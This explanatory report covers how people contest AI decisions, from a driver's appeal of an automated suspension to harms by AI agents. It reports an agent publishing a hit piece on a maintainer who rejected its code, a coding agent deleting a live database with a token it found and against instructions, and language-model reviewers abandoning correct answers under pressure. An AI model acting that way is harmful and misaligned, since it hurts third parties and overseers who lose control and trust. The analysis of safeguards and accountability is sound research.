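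The steady 60 per cent success rate at British benefit hearings does not yet show whether the new appeals are as strong as the old ones. The wait is about eight months, so most of the cases that tribunals decided in spring 2026 probably began before the latest surge. *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), a briefing from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, reports that British ombudsmen also continued to uphold most of the complaints they investigated in 2024–25, with rates from 71 to 86 per cent at four of them. It warns that AI can introduce mistakes into complaints and raise expectations of a quick answer.

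### How organisations are responding

The European Ombudsman made complaining slightly harder in October 2025, when it stopped registering complaints sent by email and directed people to an online form that explains what the office can investigate. The share of complaints outside its remit fell from about 67 per cent to 47 per cent. The form probably helped people who had misunderstood the office's role, but some with valid complaints may have given up when they had to start again. Ireland's data protection regulator asks people to keep their complaints short, according to Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*.

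In Schmitz and colleagues' collection, governments responded with their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, added friction in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. Australia, for example, has considered bringing back fees for requesting government documents. Friction is popular because an agency can introduce it quickly, while hiring staff or redesigning a service takes much longer.

But long forms and demands for formal writing no longer deter people who have a chatbot, so organisations may turn to fees and in-person appointments, which are hardest on people with little money or time. Schmitz and colleagues recommend verifying people's identity online, which would let an agency limit how many requests each person makes without charging anyone. That limit would stop one person from sending hundreds of appeals, but it wouldn't help if thousands of drivers each sent one.

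The ride-hailing company could give less weight to how well an appeal is written and ask for evidence it can check. Even documents need checking now, since people in Brazil have used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits. If the driver sends a letter from the dialysis clinic, the company may have to call the clinic to confirm it.

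## Review and remedy

Even if the clinic confirms the driver's letter, somebody has to decide whether it clears her. The company could leave that to an employee, the same fraud software or a second AI system. The company also has to decide what the reviewer sees and what the reviewer can do about a mistake.

| Choice | Options | Why it matters to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A person, an AI system, or both | People and software tend to make different mistakes |
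| Task | Decide afresh, or check the first decision | If the software followed its rule correctly, a check will find nothing wrong |
| Sight of the AI's output | Before forming a view, afterwards, or never | A high fraud score may affect how the reviewer reads her letter |
| Independence | An employee, a separate team, or an outside body | The company keeps her bonus if she loses |
| Authority | Recommend a change, or make it | A recommendation does not reopen her account |
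| Reply | A bare result, or an answer to her argument | An answer lets her see whether anyone read the letter |

The experiments described earlier measured which reviewers people prefer, which is a separate question from how often reviewers are right. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from people who check an AI's advice before anyone has objected.

### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

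People tend to rely too much on automated advice and to discount information that contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in an experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

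| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a bad suggestion, even though they could see the images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered the professionals' accuracy below what it was without help.

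Part of the problem is that correcting an AI takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. This gives some support to Sarra's prediction that an employee who has to justify every disagreement with the machine will stop disagreeing. If the company's reviewers can uphold a suspension with one click but have to fill in a page to lift it, they will probably lift too few suspensions.

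Reviewers can adopt an AI's biases as well as its errors. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices followed the racial bias in the recommendations, even when it was moderate.

Some overseers do much better. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported that 6.5 per cent of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details). They usually spotted these, and doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall. One hallucination was a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention, so a doctor could catch it by reading the report. The driver's reviewer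 could check whether the clinic exists just as easily, but would find it much harder to judge whether her pattern of trips looks suspicious.

### When people ignore good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found nearly the opposite problem in a large experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay, then used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality to predict how well an applicant would do, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

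The researchers then asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some professionals had advice from the generic AI, some had advice from the fair AI and some had none. They earned more if they picked applicants who repaid more or added faster. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

| Task and type of AI | Result of professionals' choices | Result of following the AI |
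|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI (points repaid on a loan of 100) | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 | – |
| Hiring, generic AI (correct sums) | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 | – |

Professionals with an AI did no better than those without one, and neither group clearly beat a random choice. Those with the AI followed even its strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The AI's lead over the professionals is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on the same pool of applicants that the professionals chose from. But there is no sign that the professionals made better choices when they overrode it.

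In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, professionals were no more likely to follow a fair AI than a discriminatory one, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women and Germans. The discriminatory AI led them to favour men instead, while the fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias over nationality. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

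The radiologists readily followed wrong advice, while these professionals ignored most of theirs. One possible reason is that the radiologists had just watched the AI get ten cases right, whereas the professionals never learned how any of their choices turned out, which several of them complained about in interviews. Whatever the reason, neither group could tell good advice from bad, and a company cannot fix that just by telling its reviewers to trust the software less.

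### Whether human review is worth requiring

Evidence of this kind led the legal scholar Ben Green to argue that governments should stop relying on human oversight to make algorithms safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence to support any of them. London police, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

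Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can buy a faulty algorithm, assign an employee to oversee it, and blame the employee when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and get public approval.

Green extends the argument to appeals. People have to ask for a review after the harm is done, many never will, and the reviewer is likely to judge the algorithm badly anyway. The first two points agree with the figures on who appeals. The third is less secure, because the research Green cites is mostly about people who oversee an algorithm as it makes predictions, usually with much the same information that it had. The driver's reviewer also has a letter from a dialysis clinic. Even a mediocre judge of fraud scores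 can telephone the clinic. (Green mentions one partial exception, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors.)

The case for human review is strongest when an appeal brings new evidence that a person can check, and weak when it only asks a person to judge the same data again. The company could test this by mixing old cases with known answers into its reviewers' queue and counting how many wrongful suspensions they lift and how many fraudsters they reinstate.

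### Giving a reviewer a fair chance

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on bad AI advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations are less dependable. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. The company could therefore show its reviewer the eleven trips and the driver's letter, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the fraud score. This takes longer, and the reviewer may still abandon a correct first impression after seeing a score of 97 per cent.

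A reviewer who decides the case afresh also has a better question to answer, which is whether the driver faked the rides. She did not, but she would still lose if the reviewer only checked whether the software applied the repeat-passenger rule correctly, because it did. Such a check is cheaper and may be enough when a driver complains that the log contains somebody else's trips, but it cannot deal with an objection to what the log leaves out.

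Independence matters because reviewers may favour their employer. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A reviewer whose manager counts lost bonuses is in a similar position. An outside body avoids this problem but may lack access to the evidence, as Appeals Centre Europe found when platforms failed to send the disputed content in most of its cases. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that reviewers should not only be impartial but also have access to what they need, work to published timelines, and be able to offer remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it.

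The last choice, a duty to answer the point raised, adds little work. The reviewer would have to write a sentence or two on whether the passenger was a real patient and, if so, why the suspension should stand. That is awkward to do without having read the letter. The same duty should apply to decisions to lift a suspension, so that neither decision is easier for the reviewer.

### AI reviewers that repeat the mistake

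An AI reviewer could read every appeal within minutes and apply the same standard at any hour. In some tasks it may judge about as well as an expert. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a language model that assessed answers to patients' questions about surgery, with results close to those of physicians. But the paper warns that such judges may favour their own output (self-preference) and that errors may be correlated when one AI system evaluates another.

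Correlated errors are a serious problem for appeals. Suppose fraud software wrongly closes the accounts of 100 drivers, who all appeal to an AI reviewer that recognised 80 per cent of innocent drivers in tests. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, it will clear 80 drivers. But suppose 60 of the 100 lost their accounts because they often carried the same passenger, and the reviewer has also learned to treat this as a sign of fraud. It will clear none of those 60 and 80 per cent of the other 40, or 32 in total. The test result was accurate for innocent drivers in general, but the drivers who appeal are those the first system got wrong.

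Buying the AI reviewer from a different company may help, though two models trained on similar data can fail on the same cases. Testing the reviewer on the first system's known mistakes is a better safeguard. New evidence also helps if the reviewer can use it, whereas rerunning the same fraud software on the same eleven trips will give the same answer.

### AI reviewers that give way

Language models also have the opposite fault of tending to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. A model reviewing an appeal may therefore accept the person's objection even when the original decision was right.

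Suppose 500 suspended drivers appeal, of whom 50 are innocent. The table compares four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Innocent drivers reinstated | Fraudsters reinstated | Correct decisions out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reverses | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| Reverses whenever challenged | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Gives way 30% of the time, whatever the evidence | 15 | 135 | 330 |
| Checks the evidence, with some mistakes | 40 | 20 | 470 |

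The second reviewer reinstates every driver who appeals. It therefore corrects every wrongful suspension that reaches it, and would look generous in any report of overturn rates. But a tenth of the drivers it reinstates are innocent, the same share as among those who appealed, so the review does not separate innocent drivers from guilty ones. Whether a driver stays suspended now depends on their willingness to appeal rather than on the fraud software.

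The third reviewer is worse in one respect, because it rewards repeated appeals. A driver has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding with one appeal, but an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. An honest driver who accepts the first refusal is therefore less likely to succeed than a fraudster who uses a chatbot to keep appealing.

Real models fall somewhere between these reviewers. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight language models multiple-choice questions, then challenged each model's answer with a different answer from another model. They chose cases so that the original answer was right about half of the time and the challenger's answer was right the rest of the time. Some challenges came as a follow-up message from a user. In a separate test, the model saw the two answers side by side and had to pick the better one.

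| Form of the challenge | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| Follow-up with a bare answer, formally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| "Are you sure?", with the other answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 |
| Flat statement that the answer should be different | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

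(The figures are averages over the eight models, and rounding affects some of the differences.)

The models always gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so the challenges provided some information. But a flat assertion without reasons changed their answers most often. When challenged this way, the model Llama 3.3 gave up 97.5 per cent of its right answers and 97.8 per cent of its wrong ones, almost exactly the same as the second reviewer in the table above. Adding reasons to a formal challenge also made it more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. This is worrying because chatbots can now supply pages of reasoning for any appeal.

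Kim and Khashabi treat the difference between the last two percentages as the net benefit of a challenge. This works when half of the original answers are right, as in their experiment, but an appeals process may be quite unlike that. If a share *q* of the challenged decisions were right, review changes the share of correct decisions by

(1 − *q*) × (wrong decisions given up) − *q* × (right decisions given up)

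This is positive only if *q* is below about 64 per cent for the side-by-side comparison, or about 55 per cent for the flat assertion. A company whose suspensions are mostly justified could therefore make more mistakes with such a reviewer than with none, if it counts both kinds of mistake equally. The exact limits will not carry over to fraud cases or newer models, so the company should work out its own before letting a model decide appeals.

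The experiment also suggests a partial fix. The company could start a new session and present the original decision and the driver's objection as two competing positions, without telling the model which came from a user. This format had the largest net benefit in the experiment, though the models still switched away from nearly a third of their correct answers.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) is a pilot study of medical AI agents that had to defend or revise a finding they had already stated after receiving false advice. The researchers found evidence that the supposed source of the advice affected the agents' responses, though they warn that their comparison was not entirely clean. If reviewers of appeals behave like this, the same letter might succeed from a lawyer and fail from a driver. The company could check by submitting identical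 appeals under different names.

A good test has to challenge a model's correct statements as well as its errors. The cardiologists who worked with AMIE noticed that it corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination. That is welcome, but a model that changed its answer whenever anyone questioned it would do the same.

Combining people with AI does not necessarily remove either fault. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it hard to give useful help to human judges who could see the output of an AI that was usually right. One sensible division of labour would let the AI gather records, confirm facts such as whether the clinic exists, and reinstate a driver when the facts settle the matter. Any refusal would go to a person, so no driver would lose an appeal to software alone. The AI's tendency to please would do limited harm, because the AI could act only on facts it had confirmed.

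### Arguments that people can challenge one by one

Another approach, which computer scientists call computational argumentation, builds the decision from separate arguments, so an objection must address one of them to have any effect. The system holds a claim, arguments that support or attack it, and further arguments that support or attack those. Each has a strength from 0 to 1, and a formula combines these strengths.

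Take the claim that the driver faked her rides, with a starting strength of 0.5. The eleven short trips with one passenger support it with a strength of 0.8. The possibility that the passenger was real attacks it, but nobody has given any evidence for this yet, so its strength is only 0.3. In one common formula, the claim moves towards 1 if its support is stronger than the attack on it, and towards 0 if the attack is stronger. The gap between the two sets how much of the remaining distance it covers:

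0.5 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.75

If the company suspends drivers above 0.7, she loses her account. She then sends the clinic's letter, which supports the argument that the passenger was real. The company confirms the letter and gives it a strength of 0.9, so that argument rises to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.93. The attack is now stronger than the support, and the claim falls:

0.5 − (0.93 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.435

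The company reopens her account, and everyone can see that the letter was the reason. If the company had not believed the letter, she would know what to dispute next. This is close to the exchange of arguments Sarra has in mind, and makes it harder for a reviewer to give way just because someone insists.

Repeating an argument can still affect the result. Some formulas combine the strengths of separate arguments, so three copies of a weak letter with a strength of 0.4 would together count for 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78, unless somebody notices that they are the same letter. The starting strengths are also judgments. If a system rated every driver's evidence at 0.1, drivers could formally contest a decision, but their evidence would have little effect on it.

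Gabriel Freedman and colleagues at Imperial College London have built a version in which a language model writes the arguments and sets their starting strengths. It judged whether claims were true or false about as accurately as more common ways of prompting a model. They also proved that strengthening an argument against a claim can never make the claim stronger, a guarantee that ordinary chatbots lack. But they did not test it with people appealing decisions about themselves, so it is unclear whether a driver would find a diagram of arguments easier to challenge than a letter.

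### What a successful appeal should change

Suppose the driver wins after three weeks. The company reverses the suspension and reopens her account, and many organisations would stop there. But at €500 a week, she has lost €1,500. Paying her for the lost weeks would put her where she would have been without the software's mistake. It would also give the company a reason to hurry, since every week of delay would cost it another €500.

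The company should also clear the fraud flag from her file. An insurer or another app, for example, may also have received the flag, and those copies need correcting too. She cannot request those corrections herself if she does not know who has the copies.

Reversing a suspension on appeal doesn't help drivers in the same position who never appealed. Suppose the repeat-passenger rule wrongly suspended 200 drivers this year, and 20 of them appealed and won. How the company can help the other 180 depends on why the 20 won. If the software had counted cancelled trips as completed ones, the company can correct the count, rerun its past decisions and reopen the accounts that no longer qualify for suspension. If the 20 won because of letters from clinics, the company has no such letters for the others, so it has to write to them, explain what evidence cleared the 20, and invite them to reply.

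Britain did something like the first of these in August 2020, after an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, which decide university places. Within days of the results the government went back to the grades that teachers had given, for everyone, whether or not they had complained. It could act quickly because it already had the teachers' grades. (Some teachers' grades were doubtless too generous, so this was a remedy for the algorithm's errors and not a guarantee of correct grades.)

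### How organisations respond

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) collected 43 disputes, including the A-level case, in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. The cases range from benefit cuts and false arrests to copyright claims and protests against data centres. In each, people affected by AI, or groups acting for the public, made specific demands of an organisation. The following table is a count of the paper's entries on how the organisations responded. Most responded in more than one way.

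| Response | Cases out of 43 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the system | 20 | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the A-level algorithm's results "robust" |
| Avoid scrutiny | 16 | Idaho said its formula for disability care budgets was a trade secret |
| Deny responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | 15 | Arkansas pointed out that some people gained hours of home care, when nearly half had lost many |
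| Restrict the right to challenge | 9 | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, said European regulators had no authority over it |
| Concede a little, or delay | At least 5 | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and carried on in the meantime |

An organisation can defend its use of AI by pointing to the human reviewer. UnitedHealth, an American insurer accused of using a faulty algorithm to refuse care, stressed that its tool only advised the people who made the decisions. After Detroit police arrested a pregnant woman because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed poor investigative work instead of the technology. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that such claims are sometimes fair, but Green also predicted that organisations would make them.

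Of the 43 cases, 30 led to some change, 6 ended with nothing or a symbolic gesture, and 7 were unresolved. Organisations abandoned the disputed system or practice in 16 cases, and in others they repaired a system or changed a policy. Only 7 cases are recorded as leading to compensation or restitution for the people harmed, and one of those is doubtful because the lawsuit, over unpaid wages at McDonald's, was still in progress according to the collection's own summary.

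These figures cannot show how often an ordinary appeal succeeds. Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented disputes, mostly ones that reached the press or the courts, and stopped collecting when further cases taught them nothing new. A driver whose dispute ended quietly would not appear in the collection, whether or not she got her account back. But the cases do show that fixing a system and making up for the harm it did can happen separately. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access before the courts had resolved any of the families' lawsuits against it. Arkansas, for a time, made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the algorithm that had cut their care.

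Disputes ended fastest when the harm was obvious, the responsible organisation was easy to identify and a cheap alternative was available. The A-level case met all three conditions. In Idaho, disabled people sued over their care budgets in 2012, and the state agreed in 2017 to replace its formula and improve appeals. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise the work, which was still unfinished in 2026. Pi and colleagues therefore advise people who win to plan enforcement as a separate stage. The driver, for example, would check after a month that her account is still open, the payment has arrived and the flag is gone.

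## Contesting the actions of AI agents

When the company suspended the driver, it made a decision about her, told her something about it, and could reverse it. AI agents, which carry out tasks by sending messages, making payments, changing files and the like, can leave people with much less to object to. Suppose the driver rents her car from a small firm, and a programmer at a different company asks an agent to fix a fault in the software that holds the firm's bookings. The agent deletes the bookings. When she arrives on Saturday to collect a car, the firm has no record of her.

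Nobody had made a decision about her, so she received no notice, and the harm happened before she could object. She has no contract with the programmer's company and has probably never heard of it. If an anonymous hobbyist had been running the agent, even the rental firm might not know whom to complain to.

### The user and the stranger

A user may object that an agent exceeded its instructions, while a third party may object that the agent harmed them, whatever its instructions were. For example, if an agent sends abusive messages because its user told it to, the recipient has a good complaint even though the agent followed its instructions.

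| Step | The agent's user | A third party |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alert or a log of what the agent did | Often only the harm itself, unless something shows that an agent acted and who answers for it |
| Objection | To the supplier of the agent, or to the shop, bank or host where it acted | To the user or deployer, if anyone can find them, or to the platform where the agent acted |
| Review | Did the action match the instructions? | Was the action wrongful, whatever the instructions were? |
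| Remedy | Undo the action or refund the money | Undo it, correct the record, pay for the loss |

Real cases show how far people get through these steps.

### A chatbot's promise

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight. According to the chatbot there, people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

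In February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada was therefore willing to correct the chatbot for future passengers before it would pay Moffatt.

Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The well-known phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's description of what this argument implied. The tribunal rejected it, because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including $650.88 in damages. (The individual amounts in the decision actually give damages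 of $670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

Moffatt had an identifiable company to complain to, proof of what the chatbot had written, and a loss that money could repair. Even so, the dispute took 15 months. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that this evidence would not have helped the airline. If other tribunals do the same when a deployer fails to produce its records of an agent's actions, deployers will have a reason to keep those records. But the case is a limited precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and the chatbot only gave information and did not book or cancel anything.

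### An attack by an unknown agent

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. In February 2026, Shambaugh declined a small code change proposed by a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, apparently an agent running on the OpenClaw software (Willison, 2026). The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and Shambaugh had nobody to complain to.

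The post was a kind of appeal against the rejection, and its main complaint was that Shambaugh had judged the contributor instead of the code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for declining the change. The project required a human to take part in contributions, and Shambaugh had set this easy task aside to help new programmers learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding anyway.

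Shambaugh publicly asked the agent's owner to come forward, and about six days later somebody did so anonymously. The owner called the agent a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The owner's typical guidance to the agent had been "you respond, dont ask me". The owner had also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

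Outsiders cannot fully check this account. The agent's public activity shows that it worked almost without a break for 59 hours and published the post 8 hours into that stretch, which suggests that no person was doing the work by hand. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These odds matter for research on misalignment, but Shambaugh's complaint is valid in all three cases.

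The remedies were poor. The agent published an apology but left the original post online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised within days. Shambaugh points out that the news site, unlike the agent, had a name and a reputation to protect. Shambaugh eventually asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account, because deleting it would have removed the public evidence.

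### Nine seconds

The driver's missing booking closely resembles an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose software manages bookings for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, who runs PocketOS, blames both the coding tool Cursor, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway.

The agent was working in a test version of the system when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live data. Railway's API did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

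The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes but still had no answer about recovering the data more than 30 hours later. Railway eventually recovered it, as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* confirms. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users could create tokens with narrower permissions, but the creation process did not make that option obvious. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Deletions through the software interface took effect immediately until that week, when Railway gave them the same 48 hours.

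Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. Eleven days before the incident, another customer had lost a volume through the same interface and asked for help. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A customer with a small following would have good reason to suspect that publicity got Crane's data back, though this is not proof, since the two cases may have differed technically.

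### Finding out who is responsible

Most proposals for handling such cases try to supply what was missing. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, group many of these proposals under the name "agent infrastructure", meaning systems outside an agent that shape what it can do and how others can respond. They compare an agent to a motorist. Training can improve the motorist's driving, but roads also need traffic lights and number plates.

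An AI agent's equivalent of a number plate has two parts. Identity binding checks who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions. An agent identifier marks one running copy of the agent, because two people may use the same model in different ways. The identifier can also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, so that splitting a harmful task into pieces does not hide where it came from.

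An agent can be linked to its owner's identity without making that identity public. In Shambaugh's case, GitHub could have required each agent account to carry an identifier and let a trusted intermediary hold the owner's name. Shambaugh would have sent the identifier and the post to the intermediary, which could have passed his complaint to the owner that day or revealed the owner's name for a lawsuit. An owner who expected this might also have read the post before it appeared, or at least taken it down sooner.

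Identifiers for AI agents have considerable drawbacks. Thieves can steal them, and hackers can break into the intermediary. Less anonymity can expose whistleblowers and people who are being stalked. Identifiers also achieve little until many websites require them, because someone running an agent on a home computer can leave the identifier off. For this reason, Chan and colleagues expect large platforms to matter most.

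Once people know who ran the agent, they need a log of what it did. A useful log would record the user's instruction, each action and its time, the permissions the agent used, and any approvals people gave. It should be kept where the agent cannot change it, because an agent that can delete a database may be able to delete its own log. The user will want to see the whole log, but a third party should see only the entries that concern them, so a reviewer may need to remove the rest.

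When asked to explain the deletion, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane published its answer. But the model wrote that answer afterwards, in response to an angry question, and it may be no more faithful than the reasons a model gives for refusing a loan. The record of the deletion command is much better evidence, though it shows only what happened and not why.

### Approval and delay

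Users can sometimes prevent harm if an agent needs their approval before it acts. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer" that detects risky actions and lets a user reject them or give the agent more information. The layer can also record that the user agreed to an action, which helps a third party show who was responsible.

The check on destructive actions has to be outside the agent. Crane's agent had written instructions not to do anything destructive without permission, and it deleted the volume anyway. Requiring it to type "DELETE" would not have helped much either, because the agent could have typed it itself. Crane suggests sending the confirmation request to a person by text message or email.

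Approval can become useless if an agent asks for it too often. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deletions a month, and 2 of them are mistakes. If each approval takes 10 seconds, the user spends nearly three hours a month clicking "yes", and may stop reading the requests. If the user catches half of the mistakes, one a month gets through. Now suppose the agent instead delays every deletion by 48 hours, and the user notices 90 per cent of the mistakes in that time. On average, only one mistake gets through every five months, and the user spends time only on deletions that look wrong.

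A delay works only if somebody notices the pending action in time. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, when a small office is probably empty. Railway now emails customers a link for cancelling a deletion, which gives them notice and a way to object in the same message. The waiting period can still confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw that the volumes were still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed, and kept repeating the command until Railway explained the waiting period.

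The email goes to the user, as the account holder, and the rental firms would have received nothing. A delay helps third parties only if someone tells them what is about to happen or the user remembers to protect them.

### Undoing an action

Rollback means cancelling or reversing an action after it has taken effect. It requires a technical way to restore the earlier state and a way for people to request a reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues also suggest that two users could agree in advance to reverse a deal between their agents if an independent party found that one agent had manipulated the other.

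Some actions cannot be reversed. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, this destroyed months of work. Editors can redo the work, but they cannot recover the time. Restoring Crane's database likewise did not help a customer who had needed a car that Saturday.

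Being able to undo an agent's actions easily can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could pay part of the cost of a reversal, as people do with insurance claims. That is fair to a user who ignored warnings, but third parties should not have to pay to have an agent's action reversed, because they had no chance to supervise the agent.

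### A disputed purchase

Payments are a good test of these ideas because banks and shops have handled disputes for decades. American law, for example, lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges. A bad purchase by an agent is harder to classify, because the user allowed the agent to spend money, but not on that purchase. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a panel at a banking conference in November discussed the basic problem that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

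Google's agent payment protocol, AP2, tries to supply the missing evidence with "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what someone agreed to. When a person signs with the key on their phone, anyone with the matching public key can check that the text has not changed since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one mandate for the goods and a linked one for the payment, each with a receipt. The mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute.

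Suppose the driver, with her account restored, needs winter tyres. If she is at her phone, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Her agent fills a basket, and the shop confirms the goods and the price.
2. She checks the order and signs both mandates.
3. Her digital wallet checks the payment mandate and gives the agent a credential for this payment.
4. The agent passes the credential and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the order is the one it created and takes the money.
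5. The receipts complete the record.

If she is driving, she can sign "open" mandates beforehand. According to Eco, a digital payments company, these set limits, such as acceptable shops and items, instead of approving a finished order. She asks for four tyres in size 205/55 R16, for at most €400, from either of two shops. A few days later, four tyres in the wrong size arrive, and she has paid €360.

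She notices the problem when she opens the parcel, and complains to the shop and then to her bank. A reviewer would compare the limits she signed with the order the shop filled.

| What the records show | Where the fault probably lies | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| Her signed limits included the correct size | Whoever should have checked the order against the limits | Strong, since the purchase was outside her mandate |
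| She told the agent the size, but the signed limits say only "winter tyres, up to €400" | The agent, or the app that turned her words into limits | Weak against the shop, better against the agent's supplier |
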